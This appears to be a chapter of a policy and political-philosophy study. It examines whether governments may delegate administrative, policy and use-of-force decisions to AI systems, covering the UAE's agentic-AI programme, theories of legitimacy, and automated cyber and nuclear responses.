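An agency that buys a commercial AI model gives a task to a machine and also gives a company some control over what that machine will do. An ordinary contractor works within limits that the agency writes into the contract, but the supplier of an AI model usually sets its own limits too, through terms of use that forbid certain purposes. Such limits were behind Anthropic's dispute with the US government.

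A company that refuses to sell for a particular purpose is not governing, any more than a printer who turns down an order for leaflets. But when an agency can no longer do the work without the company, the company's terms of use determine which lawful options the agency has left. Before awarding a contract, OFPP requires agencies to confirm that the contractor's role will not prevent senior managers from taking a different course. For "critical" functions, which an agency needs to control its own operations, the agency must also keep enough expertise to continue the work with its own staff or another contractor if the first one defaults.

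An agency may lose a service because the supplier enforces its terms of use, even though the supplier hasn't defaulted. The agency could find out how dependent it is by switching the model off for a week and deciding claims some other way. It could also negotiate in advance who settles a disagreement about a permitted use, and whether the service continues in the meantime. Letting the government settle such disagreements would protect its independence but remove an obstacle to abuse, so courts and legislators would need the power to stop an unlawful use themselves.

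The second handover is easy to miss when officials build the tool. British officials developed Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations, but it runs on an OpenAI model, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026). Officials at the science and technology department call such partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than procurement. A rule that covered only outsourced tasks could miss such an arrangement, even though a company controls the underlying model.

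### How the United Arab Emirates is sorting its tasks

The United Arab Emirates has had to sort tasks quickly because it plans to move half of its federal operations to AI agents. The official announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (Dubai Media Office, April 2026), described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister said the government would assess ministers on how quickly they adopted the new methods.

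In May the cabinet told every federal body to form a team under its own minister or head. It also approved a first list of services, grouped into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Federal bodies then had to identify services or processes they could redesign and launch within 90 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. Sharjah24 (2026) reported that the government wanted these bodies to choose priorities with the greatest impact on individuals and businesses.

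These criteria sort tasks by who uses a service and how much they might gain. They do not separate tasks that follow fixed rules from tasks that require judgement, or mistakes an agency can correct with a refund from mistakes that cause lasting harm. For example, renewing a residence permit and revoking one could both count as services for residents.

The government has also begun to classify "strategic" tasks, including policy work. At a workshop in August, more than 100 officials discussed the principle that "humans lead and Agentic AI enables", according to Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*. This fits OFPP's division between drafting options and determining policy, as long as officials really choose among the options. The same division could apply to the government's first four AI agents, which include one for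 procurement and one for tax audits, according to Dubai Protocol, an official site. The procurement agent, for example, could evaluate bids and leave the award to an official.

On 8 December, the UAE cabinet issued a decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI in their functions and decisions without a separate amendment to each statute, as Al Amir (2026) reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. The decree sets a clearer legal limit by barring AI systems from exercising discretion that the law gives to a federal body, though they may analyse a case and recommend an outcome. Germany draws a similar line at discretion but requires a legal provision permitting full automation, whereas the Emirati decree gives general permission.

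Under the decree, using AI does not count as delegating a power, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) (roughly, "UAE: federal decree-law to regulate the use of AI in federal entities"). The federal body therefore remains legally responsible, much as under an Australian deeming clause, even when a system's decisions take effect automatically. Human oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, and can take different forms, so it need not involve a person examining each case. People must be told that AI was involved if it played a substantial part in preparing a decision with legal effect on them, subject to secrecy and security. They keep any rights of appeal they have under existing law.

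The decree exempts systems that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, and that cannot direct the work or act through other tools. A model that recommended refusing a permit would seem to fall outside the decree, even if the official approved every recommendation. OFPP worries that a contractor in the same position could pre-empt the official.

The target also gives ministers a reason to classify services as not requiring discretion. Suppose a ministry has 200 services, must move half of them, and finds that 120 require discretion. It can fully automate only 80, so to reach 100 it could reclassify 20 services, replace discretion with fixed rules, or count services in which AI only prepares the decision. Neither the April nor the May announcement defines a transformed service. The cabinet still has to issue general rules under the decree, and could define the term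 there. It approved the first list of services about seven months before the decree barred AI from exercising discretion.

Private suppliers are also part of the programme. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a national platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents, and 17 partners have joined it, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. Running the agents on government infrastructure gives the state more control over its data, but a company could still restrict how the government uses its model. Having 17 partners reduces that risk only if a ministry can switch an agent from one company's model to another's without rebuilding it.

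## Can delegation be illegitimate even if people accept it and the machine decides well?

Under the Emirati decree, officials keep discretionary decisions even where a machine would make better ones. Anyone who loses out as a result could reasonably ask what the rule protects. A common answer in political philosophy is that a government needs the right to make a decision as well as the ability to make it well. If so, an accurate and popular system could still be illegitimate.

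### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) makes the case for delegation about as strong as it can be. Technocracy is rule by technical experts. Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin, which returns policies when people give it goals and constraints. The box clearly outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Should the society use it?

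Sætra's argument for using AI in this way has three premises. First, a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics. Second, the society should then adopt the policies that serve those values best. Third, in some fields, such as engineering and economic policy, AI finds and carries out such policies better than people do. He concludes that AI should have the power to make policy in those fields. He did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough, and he was happy for readers to ignore the argument until it was.

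People would keep a good deal of power, since they would choose the society's goals democratically, supervise the machine, and have a backup in case it failed or they wanted to use it less. Sætra thinks participation could even increase, because it is easier to debate what a society values than the details of a tax code. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which ordinary people helped design an algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. He also rejects a general ban on computers making decisions that affect people's wellbeing, because it would rule out even brake assistance in cars.

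The argument is missing a step, because knowing which policy a society should adopt does not settle who has the right to adopt it. A neighbour who knows exactly how a family should spend its money still has no right to take over its bank account. Sætra can answer that people would give the box its power, just as a family can hire someone to manage its money. The question is then whether people can give this power away, and on what conditions.

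A University of Oslo summary of Sætra's work says his argument challenges people who value democracy, and that they may need new and stronger defences of it. Sætra isn't campaigning for rule by machine. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that every democracy contains some technocracy but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

### Acts that only officials can perform

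Sætra thinks a society should use the box if God made it. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Reclaiming the Public*, would refuse to use it even then. They discuss a passage in Exodus in which, on the traditional reading, the Israelites promise to obey God's rules before hearing them. The rules are just by definition, but Dorfman and Harel still call the system despotic, because God may have made the rules *for* the Israelites without making them *in their name*. Their argument, applied to punishment, runs as follows.

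1. Some acts, such as punishing a criminal, achieve their purpose only if the state performs them.
2. An act is the state's only if whoever performs it defers to the public's point of view, so that citizens share responsibility for it.
3. A machine's decisions do not meet this condition.
4. A machine therefore cannot punish anyone on the state's behalf, however fair its sentences are.

The first premise treats punishment as public condemnation. Even if a homeowner locks a burglar in the cellar for exactly as long as a court would have jailed him, the community has not condemned the burglar. Dorfman and Harel describe this in an earlier article, *The Case Against Privatization*, as a difference between conforming to the state's orders and executing them. They apply the same reasoning to war.

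*What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026), a critical review, summarises Dorfman and Harel's account of the second premise. To meet it, officials must belong to a community that works out together what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to guide that community. Dorfman and Harel support the third premise with three conditions for a public decision: people must be able to understand the reasons for it, take part in making it, and challenge it. *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), their book's chapter on AI, describes AI's failure to meet these conditions as "structural, rather than contingent or transitory".

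They draw a weaker conclusion about services that do not have to be public, such as forestry. Handing over any one of these may be harmless, but a state that hands over hundreds leaves its citizens with little they can regard as their own doing. A cost-benefit study of each service separately would miss this loss.

Chiara Cordelli makes a related case against private contractors in *The Privatized State* (2020). Contractors have to fill gaps in the law with their own judgement. Cordelli argues that they have no authority to make rules for their fellow citizens, so the people they deal with end up subject to someone else's private will. Her argument has the advantage of not depending on a theory of punishment. As she points out, Dorfman and Harel's argument does not address people who think that punishment is for retribution or rehabilitation. A program has no private will, but its supplier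 may, so Cordelli's reasoning applies most directly to a company that decides how its model handles the cases the law leaves open.

Volokh gives the best reply, which disputes the second premise. He doubts that anyone can act in the name of millions of people who disagree. Someone who chooses a present by thinking hard about a friend's tastes is buying it for the friend, but the friend did not choose it. Dorfman and Harel accept that representing a whole population has to be looser than representing one person. Volokh answers that the looser it gets, the less sense it makes to treat the result as the citizens' own decision. He also points to juries and independent agencies, which exercise the state's power although politicians cannot direct them.

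He asks critics of privatization to imagine a clever privatizer who writes every missing safeguard into the next contract. Someone automating decisions could do much the same by publishing the program's rules, inviting comments on them and setting up appeals. New Zealand's fixed-criteria benefit reviews could probably meet all three of Dorfman and Harel's conditions if the ministry consulted people properly. The conditions do count against opaque systems, and against human agencies that decide in private.

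Dorfman and Harel can exclude every machine only by requiring that officials belong to a community that interprets the public interest together. This requirement is hard to defend because juries consist of strangers who meet for one case. Their objection to machines is still persuasive for punishment, because a prisoner sentenced by a program alone could fairly ask who was condemning him, but it is much less persuasive for a routine pension payment.

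### Reasons that citizens can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that rule by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because people can no longer take part in them or understand them. Lazar (2022) develops the point about understanding in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*.

1. A government may normally exercise power only if its citizens can tell that it is following the rules and has the right to act.
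2. Citizens can tell this only if the government can explain how it decides, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow.
3. Nobody can explain in those terms how some systems decide.
4. A government should therefore not normally use those systems to exercise power, even if they decide well.

The word "normally" allows for emergencies, since Lazar accepts that a sufficiently important goal can outweigh the lack of legitimacy. To support the first premise, he imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, none of the constables can prove their authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

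The government owes these explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. It does not have to explain every decision to everyone, but it must be able to show which rules and data a system uses, whether the system treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the facts would reverse the result. An army acts in the public's name but does not owe the enemy an explanation, so it can explain its use of AI to elected representatives behind closed doors.

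One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has clinical trials and that patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. A benefits office may want to save money at the claimant's expense, and often nobody can test its predictions properly. But researchers can run trials on some government systems, as Grimon and Mills did with child protection scores, and the magical box passes every test by definition.

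Lazar's objection to the box has to rely on the value of self-determination. He compares a person who runs their life by horoscopes, and happens to do well, with one who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The second person governs their own life more fully. But the box's users are closer to a patient who takes a well-tested drug without knowing any chemistry, because they are not relying on luck. Few people would say that such a patient has given up control of their life.

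In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies to Danaher that opacity makes a system illegitimate only when it leads a government to violate people's rights or its own obligations. On this view, an opaque program that decides which streetlights to repair first may wrong nobody, while one that stops a family's income may wrong them if they have a right to know the case against them.

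The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens have an interest in being able to *see* that the state treats them as equals, which gives a reason to care about more than individual rights. Statistical scores make equal treatment hard to see. Suppose a program flags a claimant because people who move house often have been overpaid in the past. That fact about other people does not tell her what is wrong with her own claim. A legislature could try to fix this by publicly debating its reasons for using the score and having a person hear every appeal. That may be enough if a flag only prompts a phone call, but it seems too little if the flag stops her payments.

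Human officials can be opaque too. Lazar replies that an institution can show what evidence it used and what procedure it followed without anyone having to know what its officials were thinking. Sætra adds that politicians rarely understand how their economists reach a recommendation, and that they could judge an AI by its results, as they judge economists. He also reports Danaher's answer that an existing problem does not justify a worse one.

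This objection does not apply to all machines, because anyone can follow a program with a few published rules. But it can apply to simple systems as well as complex ones. Robodebt used simple income averaging, and Lazar observes that explaining the method was enough to show that the government should not have used it. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions, is secret because a company owns it. A government can end that kind of opacity by refusing to buy secret systems, but a large neural network is hard to explain even when it is not secret.

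### Somebody to answer

1. Whoever exercises public power must answer for it, by explaining bad decisions, correcting them and losing the power after serious misuse.
2. A machine cannot answer in this way, because it has no office or reputation to lose.
3. The minister, the supplier and the engineers each control only part of what the machine does, and none of them can foresee all its decisions.
4. Nobody therefore answers for some of its decisions.

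Sætra replies that a society can decide who answers for the machine's decisions. It could make the producers legally responsible, or set up a human council to supervise the machine. Australia's deeming clauses already name a responsible office-holder for some automated decisions. The third premise is then no longer a barrier, because democracies have long held ministers responsible for decisions they did not foresee.

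A person who is named as responsible for a system but cannot change it can only apologise for it. Sætra concedes that ministers could not answer for a policy-making AI as they do for their officials, because nobody would assume that the ministers controlled it. The members of his council could not answer for it either, unless they understood the system and could stop it. If producers were liable, a court could order a company to pay for unlawful harm, but voters could not remove its managers over a policy that was lawful but cruel.

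Lazar wants an audit trail that traces each decision to whoever made it, then to whoever authorised them, and so on back to the public. In his example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, which would affect bail decisions in dozens of places. Previously, only legislatures and courts could have had such a wide effect. An audit trail would stop at the engineers' choice of definition, because no public body had authorised them to make it.

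Large bureaucracies have the same defect when so many officials handle a file that none is clearly to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The objection would rule out machines altogether only if whoever made a decision had to answer for it in person, but that requirement would also stop ministers from answering for their clerks' decisions. A more modest version of the objection applies to any arrangement in which the person who takes the blame has no control over the decision. Automation makes such an arrangement more likely, particularly when a department depends on one supplier.

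### Choosing what to aim at

Much like König, Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that algorithms can only solve problems that somebody has already defined. In his view, a decision is political when the experts have said all they can and it still isn't clear what to do. Sætra largely agrees, which is why he leaves the goals to people. An objection to Sætra's system therefore needs the third premise below.

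1. Politics consists partly in deciding what to aim at when people disagree.
2. An optimizer needs an aim before it can start.
3. Choosing the means often settles questions about aims on which nobody has voted.
4. A machine that chooses the means therefore decides some of the aims too, without the authority to do so.

Sætra mentions a simulation in which an AI system designed taxes that both raised productivity and reduced inequality. Nobody has to choose between two goals while a policy can improve both. Eventually, though, advancing one goal will set back the other. Suppose voters have asked for higher incomes and less poverty, and the box has found two plans.

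| Plan | Rise in average income | Fall in the poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1 percentage point |
| B | 1% | 2.5 percentage points |

Choosing B over A means giving up 2 percentage points of income growth to cut poverty by a further 1.5 points. B is better only if cutting poverty by one point is worth more than about 1.3 points of growth. The voters asked for both goals but did not say how much growth they would give up to reduce poverty. If the box picks a plan, whoever set that trade-off has made a political choice, as with the formulas for the hardship fund.

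The best reply is that the box could return both plans and let people vote. This would work well for a few big choices, but a tax code contains thousands of smaller ones, such as how to treat a grandmother who looks after children unpaid, and no electorate could vote on them all. Officials already settle many such questions, and central banks weigh inflation against unemployment, so the objection also applies to large bureaucracies. An official who notices that a technical rule touches on a current controversy can refer it to the minister, and a machine would need a reliable way to do the same.

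Innerarity goes further and claims that AI is by its nature unsuited to politics, because algorithms need clear categories and handle ambiguity and context badly. He submitted his paper in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Users can now discuss a vague request with a language model, which can generate clarifying questions and several competing aims, so his argument is no longer a good reason to think an AI takeover of politics is impossible.

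His other argument does not depend on what machines can do. He says democracies often make better decisions than other systems, but their legitimacy comes from popular authorization, not from the quality of their decisions. If a machine or a brilliant philosopher proposed excellent aims, people would still need to adopt them.

### Belief in legitimacy

Even if legitimacy depends on authorization, people's approval of a system is not enough to make it legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber wrote that all authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". This belief is perceived legitimacy, which explains why people obey but not whether they should.

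Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that researchers who study automated decisions often confuse people's belief that an authority is legitimate with legitimacy itself. Sætra, for example, states one objection as the claim that people "will not deem" a government legitimate if they do not take part in it. This is a prediction about public opinion, so an effective advertising campaign could prove it wrong without giving anyone a say in government.

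The political theorist David Beetham criticised Weber on this point in 1991. He argued that power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it, rather than when they merely believe it is legitimate. He also required those in power to follow the established rules, and the people under them to show consent by their actions. A town's residents might trust an automated benefits system and also think that nobody should lose their income without a hearing, while the system stops payments without one and without their knowledge. Weber's standard would count the system as legitimate until the residents found out, but Beetham's would not, because the system violates a principle they hold. Beetham's standard is also limited, because a society that sincerely believed machines should rule could meet it.

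The philosopher A. John Simmons separates the justification of a state from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is good to have one like it, and legitimate if it has a right to rule the particular people it governs. Even an excellent school is not entitled to enrol a child without asking and then bill the parents. Better outcomes could therefore justify having the machine without giving it or its operators any rights over a particular citizen. Simmons thinks the right to rule requires each person's actual consent, and he concludes that existing states generally lack that right. His standard is too strict to show what is special about machines, because states run by people generally fail it too.

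An ordinary government can more easily meet David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He argues that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people could always dispute who the experts are. Giving graduates extra votes, for example, might increase the influence of any prejudices graduates share. People could object to an AI ruler in the same way, because its testers have to choose what counts as a good result.

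Estlund's question is hard to answer for a machine whose only claim to power is its accuracy, but easier for a program that a legislature has authorised and can withdraw. Results also matter to Estlund, who defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. An accurate program still needs authorisation, though its accuracy can be a good reason for a legislature to grant it.

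### What consent would need

Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. Consent has this effect only if people know what they are agreeing to, have a reasonable alternative, and can change their minds. Others must also be able to check that they have agreed.

A claimant who ticks a box accepting automated processing meets almost none of these conditions. She doesn't know how the program decides, her alternative is to go without the money, and she cannot withdraw her agreement without giving up her claim. Her agreement can also affect others, because a system can use her data to draw conclusions about similar people who never agreed. Stone and Mittelstadt likewise find that automated systems often fail the test of consent because they are opaque and unavoidable. They are, however, cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

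They think an office that holds a power legitimately can use new computers to exercise it without a fresh mandate. It needs a new mandate when automation changes the power itself or brings in somebody new, such as a supplier whose engineers make choices that officials used to make.

A parliament can meet the three conditions better than a claimant can, but not automatically. Its members need to know what a system will do and how it might fail. In New Zealand, they had less information because officials had blacked out part of the official assessment of the bill. Members also need to compare the system with a realistic alternative, such as an office with more staff. Finally, they need to be able to reverse the delegation, which requires both the power to repeal the law and staff who can still process claims.

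The public can therefore sincerely approve of delegation without having approved what the government has actually done. The British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that such approval can quickly disappear when people learn of a serious problem. Suppose that 60 people in 100 approve of an automated benefits system, but the department has not told them that it could no longer process claims by hand. If it did, only 25 of them would still approve.

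By Weber's standard, the system loses its legitimacy when the news breaks, even though the system itself hasn't changed. A consent theorist would say that the 35 never agreed to the system as it was, because they thought the government could undo it. Beetham's standard would probably give the same result if the 35 already believed that a government should be able to reverse such a decision.

If the department did not know about the risk either, people gave sound approval on the best information available, but the department has to ask for approval again once it learns more. If it had published a clear warning that few people read, their approval would probably stand, because Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out about the risk. A sentence buried in a technical annex would not meet that requirement.

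Timing matters more for this risk than for most. The public can demand a repair when it learns that a program miscalculates rent, but once the department can no longer work without the program, it is too late to fix the dependence. The department therefore has to tell people about the risk before it lets the experienced staff go. Even a fully informed public cannot agree on behalf of future voters, who will inherit a system that they cannot easily remove.

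Better information can also increase approval. As with the autonomous drone, people who expect a system to make many errors may reject one they would accept if they knew the facts. A consent theorist should give more weight to the informed view in either case.

Waiting for public opinion to correct itself is risky, because people rarely re-examine an institution they rely on every day. Stone and Mittelstadt call this embeddedness. They add that automated systems look objective and that their owners often keep them secret. Volkswagen, for example, had a good reputation until its misconduct became public. Opinion still matters in practice, since a government that fears losing support has a reason to improve its system.

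Informed approval may also come mostly from people who will never be subject to the system. If 90% of voters do not claim benefits, they can outvote the claimants and approve an error-prone program that stops only other people's payments. A fair vote gives claimants an equal say but not necessarily any influence on the result. They also need rights that the majority's approval cannot remove, such as the right to a hearing before their payments stop.

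## May a government delegate the decision to use force?

Benefit claimants can at least vote, even if others outvote them. But most of the people a government's weapons might kill are foreigners, who had no part in authorising those weapons and cannot appeal afterwards. Much therefore depends on who in the government holds the power to use force and how far down they may delegate it. In the United States, both differ depending on whether the decision is to start a war, use a nuclear weapon or strike a particular target.

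| Decision | Who holds the power | What they have passed down | What a machine could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a war | Congress, although the President may repel a sudden attack | Congress lets the President decide whether to fight, and presidents let officers take some actions without asking | Striking back at an attacker under rules approved beforehand |
| Using a nuclear weapon | The President alone | Some Cold War presidents gave commanders authority for emergencies | Warning of an attack, advising, or launching |
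| Striking a particular target | Commanders, under the President | Officers and crews choose targets within their orders | Finding targets, proposing them, or attacking them |

### From Congress to the President

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. At the 1787 convention that drafted it, Pierce Butler suggested giving the power to the President instead. The record shows no support for him, and Elbridge Gerry replied that he had never expected to hear such a motion in a republic.

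Congress authorised the President to use force in Vietnam, the Persian Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq, but left him to decide whether and when to do so. The 2002 resolution on Iraq let him use the armed forces "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" against the threat from that country. *Delegating War Powers*, a history of the practice, concludes that the central constitutional question is how much of its war power Congress may delegate, although most of the debate is about how much power the President has without Congress.

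Under the intelligible principle test, Congress probably could not let the President start wars anywhere for any reason, but naming a place or a threat would easily be enough. Some judges who want a stricter test for domestic regulation would exempt foreign affairs. American history gives that exemption little support, because Congress delegated the power to start wars only rarely and narrowly before the Cold War. But history also does not show that Congress may never delegate this power. Objections to delegating it have resurfaced repeatedly, but they are now a minority view.

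These authorisations all left a person to decide whether to use force at the time. In 2003 the President could have read a new intelligence report and called off the invasion of Iraq, and Congress could have questioned him about his decision.

### Seven officials with advance authority

US presidents have delegated some of their power to the military. Dwight Eisenhower authorised seven military officials in advance to launch nuclear weapons, for emergencies when nobody could reach him in time. More recently, presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without presidential approval.

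In *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examines how presidents delegate national security decisions to lower-ranking officials. Such delegation makes it harder to tell who is accountable for a decision, and the official may not do what the President would have wanted. Junior officials are usually less alert to the wider foreign policy consequences. If the authority goes to anyone below the defense secretary, control also moves from civilians to the military. Deeks found that Congress, and sometimes even the President, did not know of every delegation in force, and presidents are unlikely to revoke delegations they don't know about.

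Eisenhower still had a good reason to delegate. If he had kept the decision to himself and an attack had destroyed Washington, nobody could have decided. Delegating even to an officer with rather different views would then have been better than keeping the decision, as in the simple model of delegation. But that reason applies only to such an emergency, and the officers held their authority every day.

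### A cyber system that strikes back

Deeks has extended her analysis from officers to machines in "Delegating War Initiation to Machines". UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* presents the paper.

1. Some attacks unfold faster than people can react, so governments have a reason to let machines respond.
2. Some of those responses could start a war.
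3. A government that lets a machine respond in this way may in effect have delegated the decision to start a war.
4. It should therefore check whether its law permits this, as it would if the delegate were an officer.

The technology for the first step has existed for years. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) describes a tool called Tutelage that inspected three million packets of data per second on a Defense Department network to prevent attacks. The National Security Agency reportedly built, or tried to build, a system that would detect attacks, stop them and launch counterattacks by itself. One of Deeks's examples for the second step is a system that responds to an attack on military bases by setting off "implants", pieces of code that the defender has already hidden in the attacker's networks and that can cause physical damage.

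Suppose a president approves a rule for an automated system in January. If somebody disables a military base's network, and the system calculates a probability of at least 95% that country X did it, the system activates malware planted in X's power stations. In June an attack disables a base's network, and four seconds later X's capital loses power.

The president chose the trigger, the level of confidence and the target, which is more than Congress decided in the Iraq resolution. But in June nobody considered whether to strike. Perhaps the two countries were about to sign a ceasefire, or a third country had hijacked X's computers to start a war. One of Eisenhower's seven officials might have noticed either of these. The rule could contain an exception for ceasefires, but only if somebody thought of it in January.

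Even so, approval in advance sometimes amounts to a human decision. When a captain switches on a gun that automatically shoots down missiles heading for the ship, hardly anything that could happen in the next hour would make it wrong to shoot one down. The captain can foresee what the gun will do and why. Many things could make the counterstrike wrong, and most of them don't appear in the data the system receives. The use of force is also a prerogative, so tests can measure how often the system identifies the attacker correctly, but not whether it is right to retaliate.

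Whoever approves such a rule also needs to know what share of the strikes would be mistakes. Suppose the system analyses 10,000 intrusions over several years, and X is behind ten of them. It recognises all ten and wrongly blames X for one in 1,000 of the others. It will then strike X about 20 times, and about half of those strikes will be mistakes. A president who had heard only that the system was 99.9% accurate would not have knowingly approved that rate of mistaken strikes.

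The need for speed justifies delegating only some responses to an attack. A machine can block hostile traffic or disconnect the base within seconds, and neither is likely to start a war. Cutting the power in X's capital would not restore the base's network, so a person can make that decision an hour later. The hardest case is an attack that the defender can stop only by disabling the computers it comes from. A narrow rule might allow a machine to do that, although those computers could belong to a hospital whose network the attacker has taken over.

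Deeks's main concern is democratic control. Many constitutions let the executive answer a sudden attack without a vote, and cyber operations are already hard for legislatures to follow. An autonomous system could bring a country to the edge of war before its parliament, or even its foreign ministry, knew that anything had happened. She wants legislatures to build technical expertise and consider laws that limit how the executive develops and uses such systems. She also wants civilian policymakers and lawyers from several agencies to help write the rules. In the example, all these people working in January would probably produce a better rule with more authority, but they would know no more than the president did about the situation in June.

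Two such systems could also trigger each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) discusses a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet at their border. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot records the shots. If it fired back and the Estonian robot returned fire, the two countries could be fighting before either patrol leader had given an order. This could happen even if both governments had approved only a reasonable-sounding rule about self-defence.

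A machine can also influence the decision to go to war by advising the people who make it. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) consider it inevitable that AI will contribute more directly to such decisions. They worry less about machines escaping human control than about leaders giving up responsibility because they mistake a system's output for careful judgement. They base this partly on the view that language models only imitate reasoning, but the danger would remain even if the models did reason. A prime minister who could tell parliament only that the system had recommended war would not have answered for the decision, however good the system's reasoning was.

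### Human control of nuclear weapons

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the consent of Congress or the defence secretary. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out such an order. This policy protects the human steps between the order and the launch, but it does not stop a president from relying on an AI system's warning or advice when giving the order. It is also weaker than a prohibition.

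In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made their own commitments. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They called for a binding agreement among more nuclear powers, and for each country to write the commitment into its own law. They conceded that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but no state is likely to show them its launch-control software.

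The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision, with a Cold War system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. A person therefore still made the final decision, much as under Eisenhower's arrangement.

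A person in the chain of command can make a crucial difference. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and did not pass the warning on. A machine might have made the same judgement if its designers had foreseen that kind of false alarm. But no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so designers have very little real data to train or test such a system.

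Those who favour automation fear that a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they can respond. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster and stealthier weapons might force the United States to build its own version of Dead Hand. An automatic response would supposedly deter an enemy who hoped to win by striking first. A government can also deter such an enemy by protecting enough of its weapons, such as those on submarines, to retaliate later. Schwartz and Horowitz prefer this remedy.

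### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to win a confrontation. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, which pressures the other driver to swerve. Automating a nuclear launch might similarly pressure the other side to back down.

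Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this in three experiments in Britain. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In a later version, he threatened to answer any such attack with at least one nuclear weapon. Each member of the public read either that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically or a version of the threat without automation, while the MPs read both in random order.

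In the first experiment, participants put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Strong opposition to defying Putin also rose, from 10.9% to 20%. In this version, a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left "rather than Putin" out of the second experiment because a real system might include a way to override it. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

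The results for MPs were weaker.

| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to attacking (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental nuclear launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found both explicit threats more believable than the vague warning, but automation did not significantly change how believable they found the threat or how they rated the risk of an accident. Automation did reduce the share who supported defying Putin by about nine percentage points, or roughly ten of the 117 MPs.

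The automated threat worked better without being more believable, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to something so unusual. The experiment tested neither explanation. Each MP read both versions, so some may have answered differently only because the contrast suggested that they should.

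The scenario also removed a large practical obstacle by stating that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it would have a reason to bluff.

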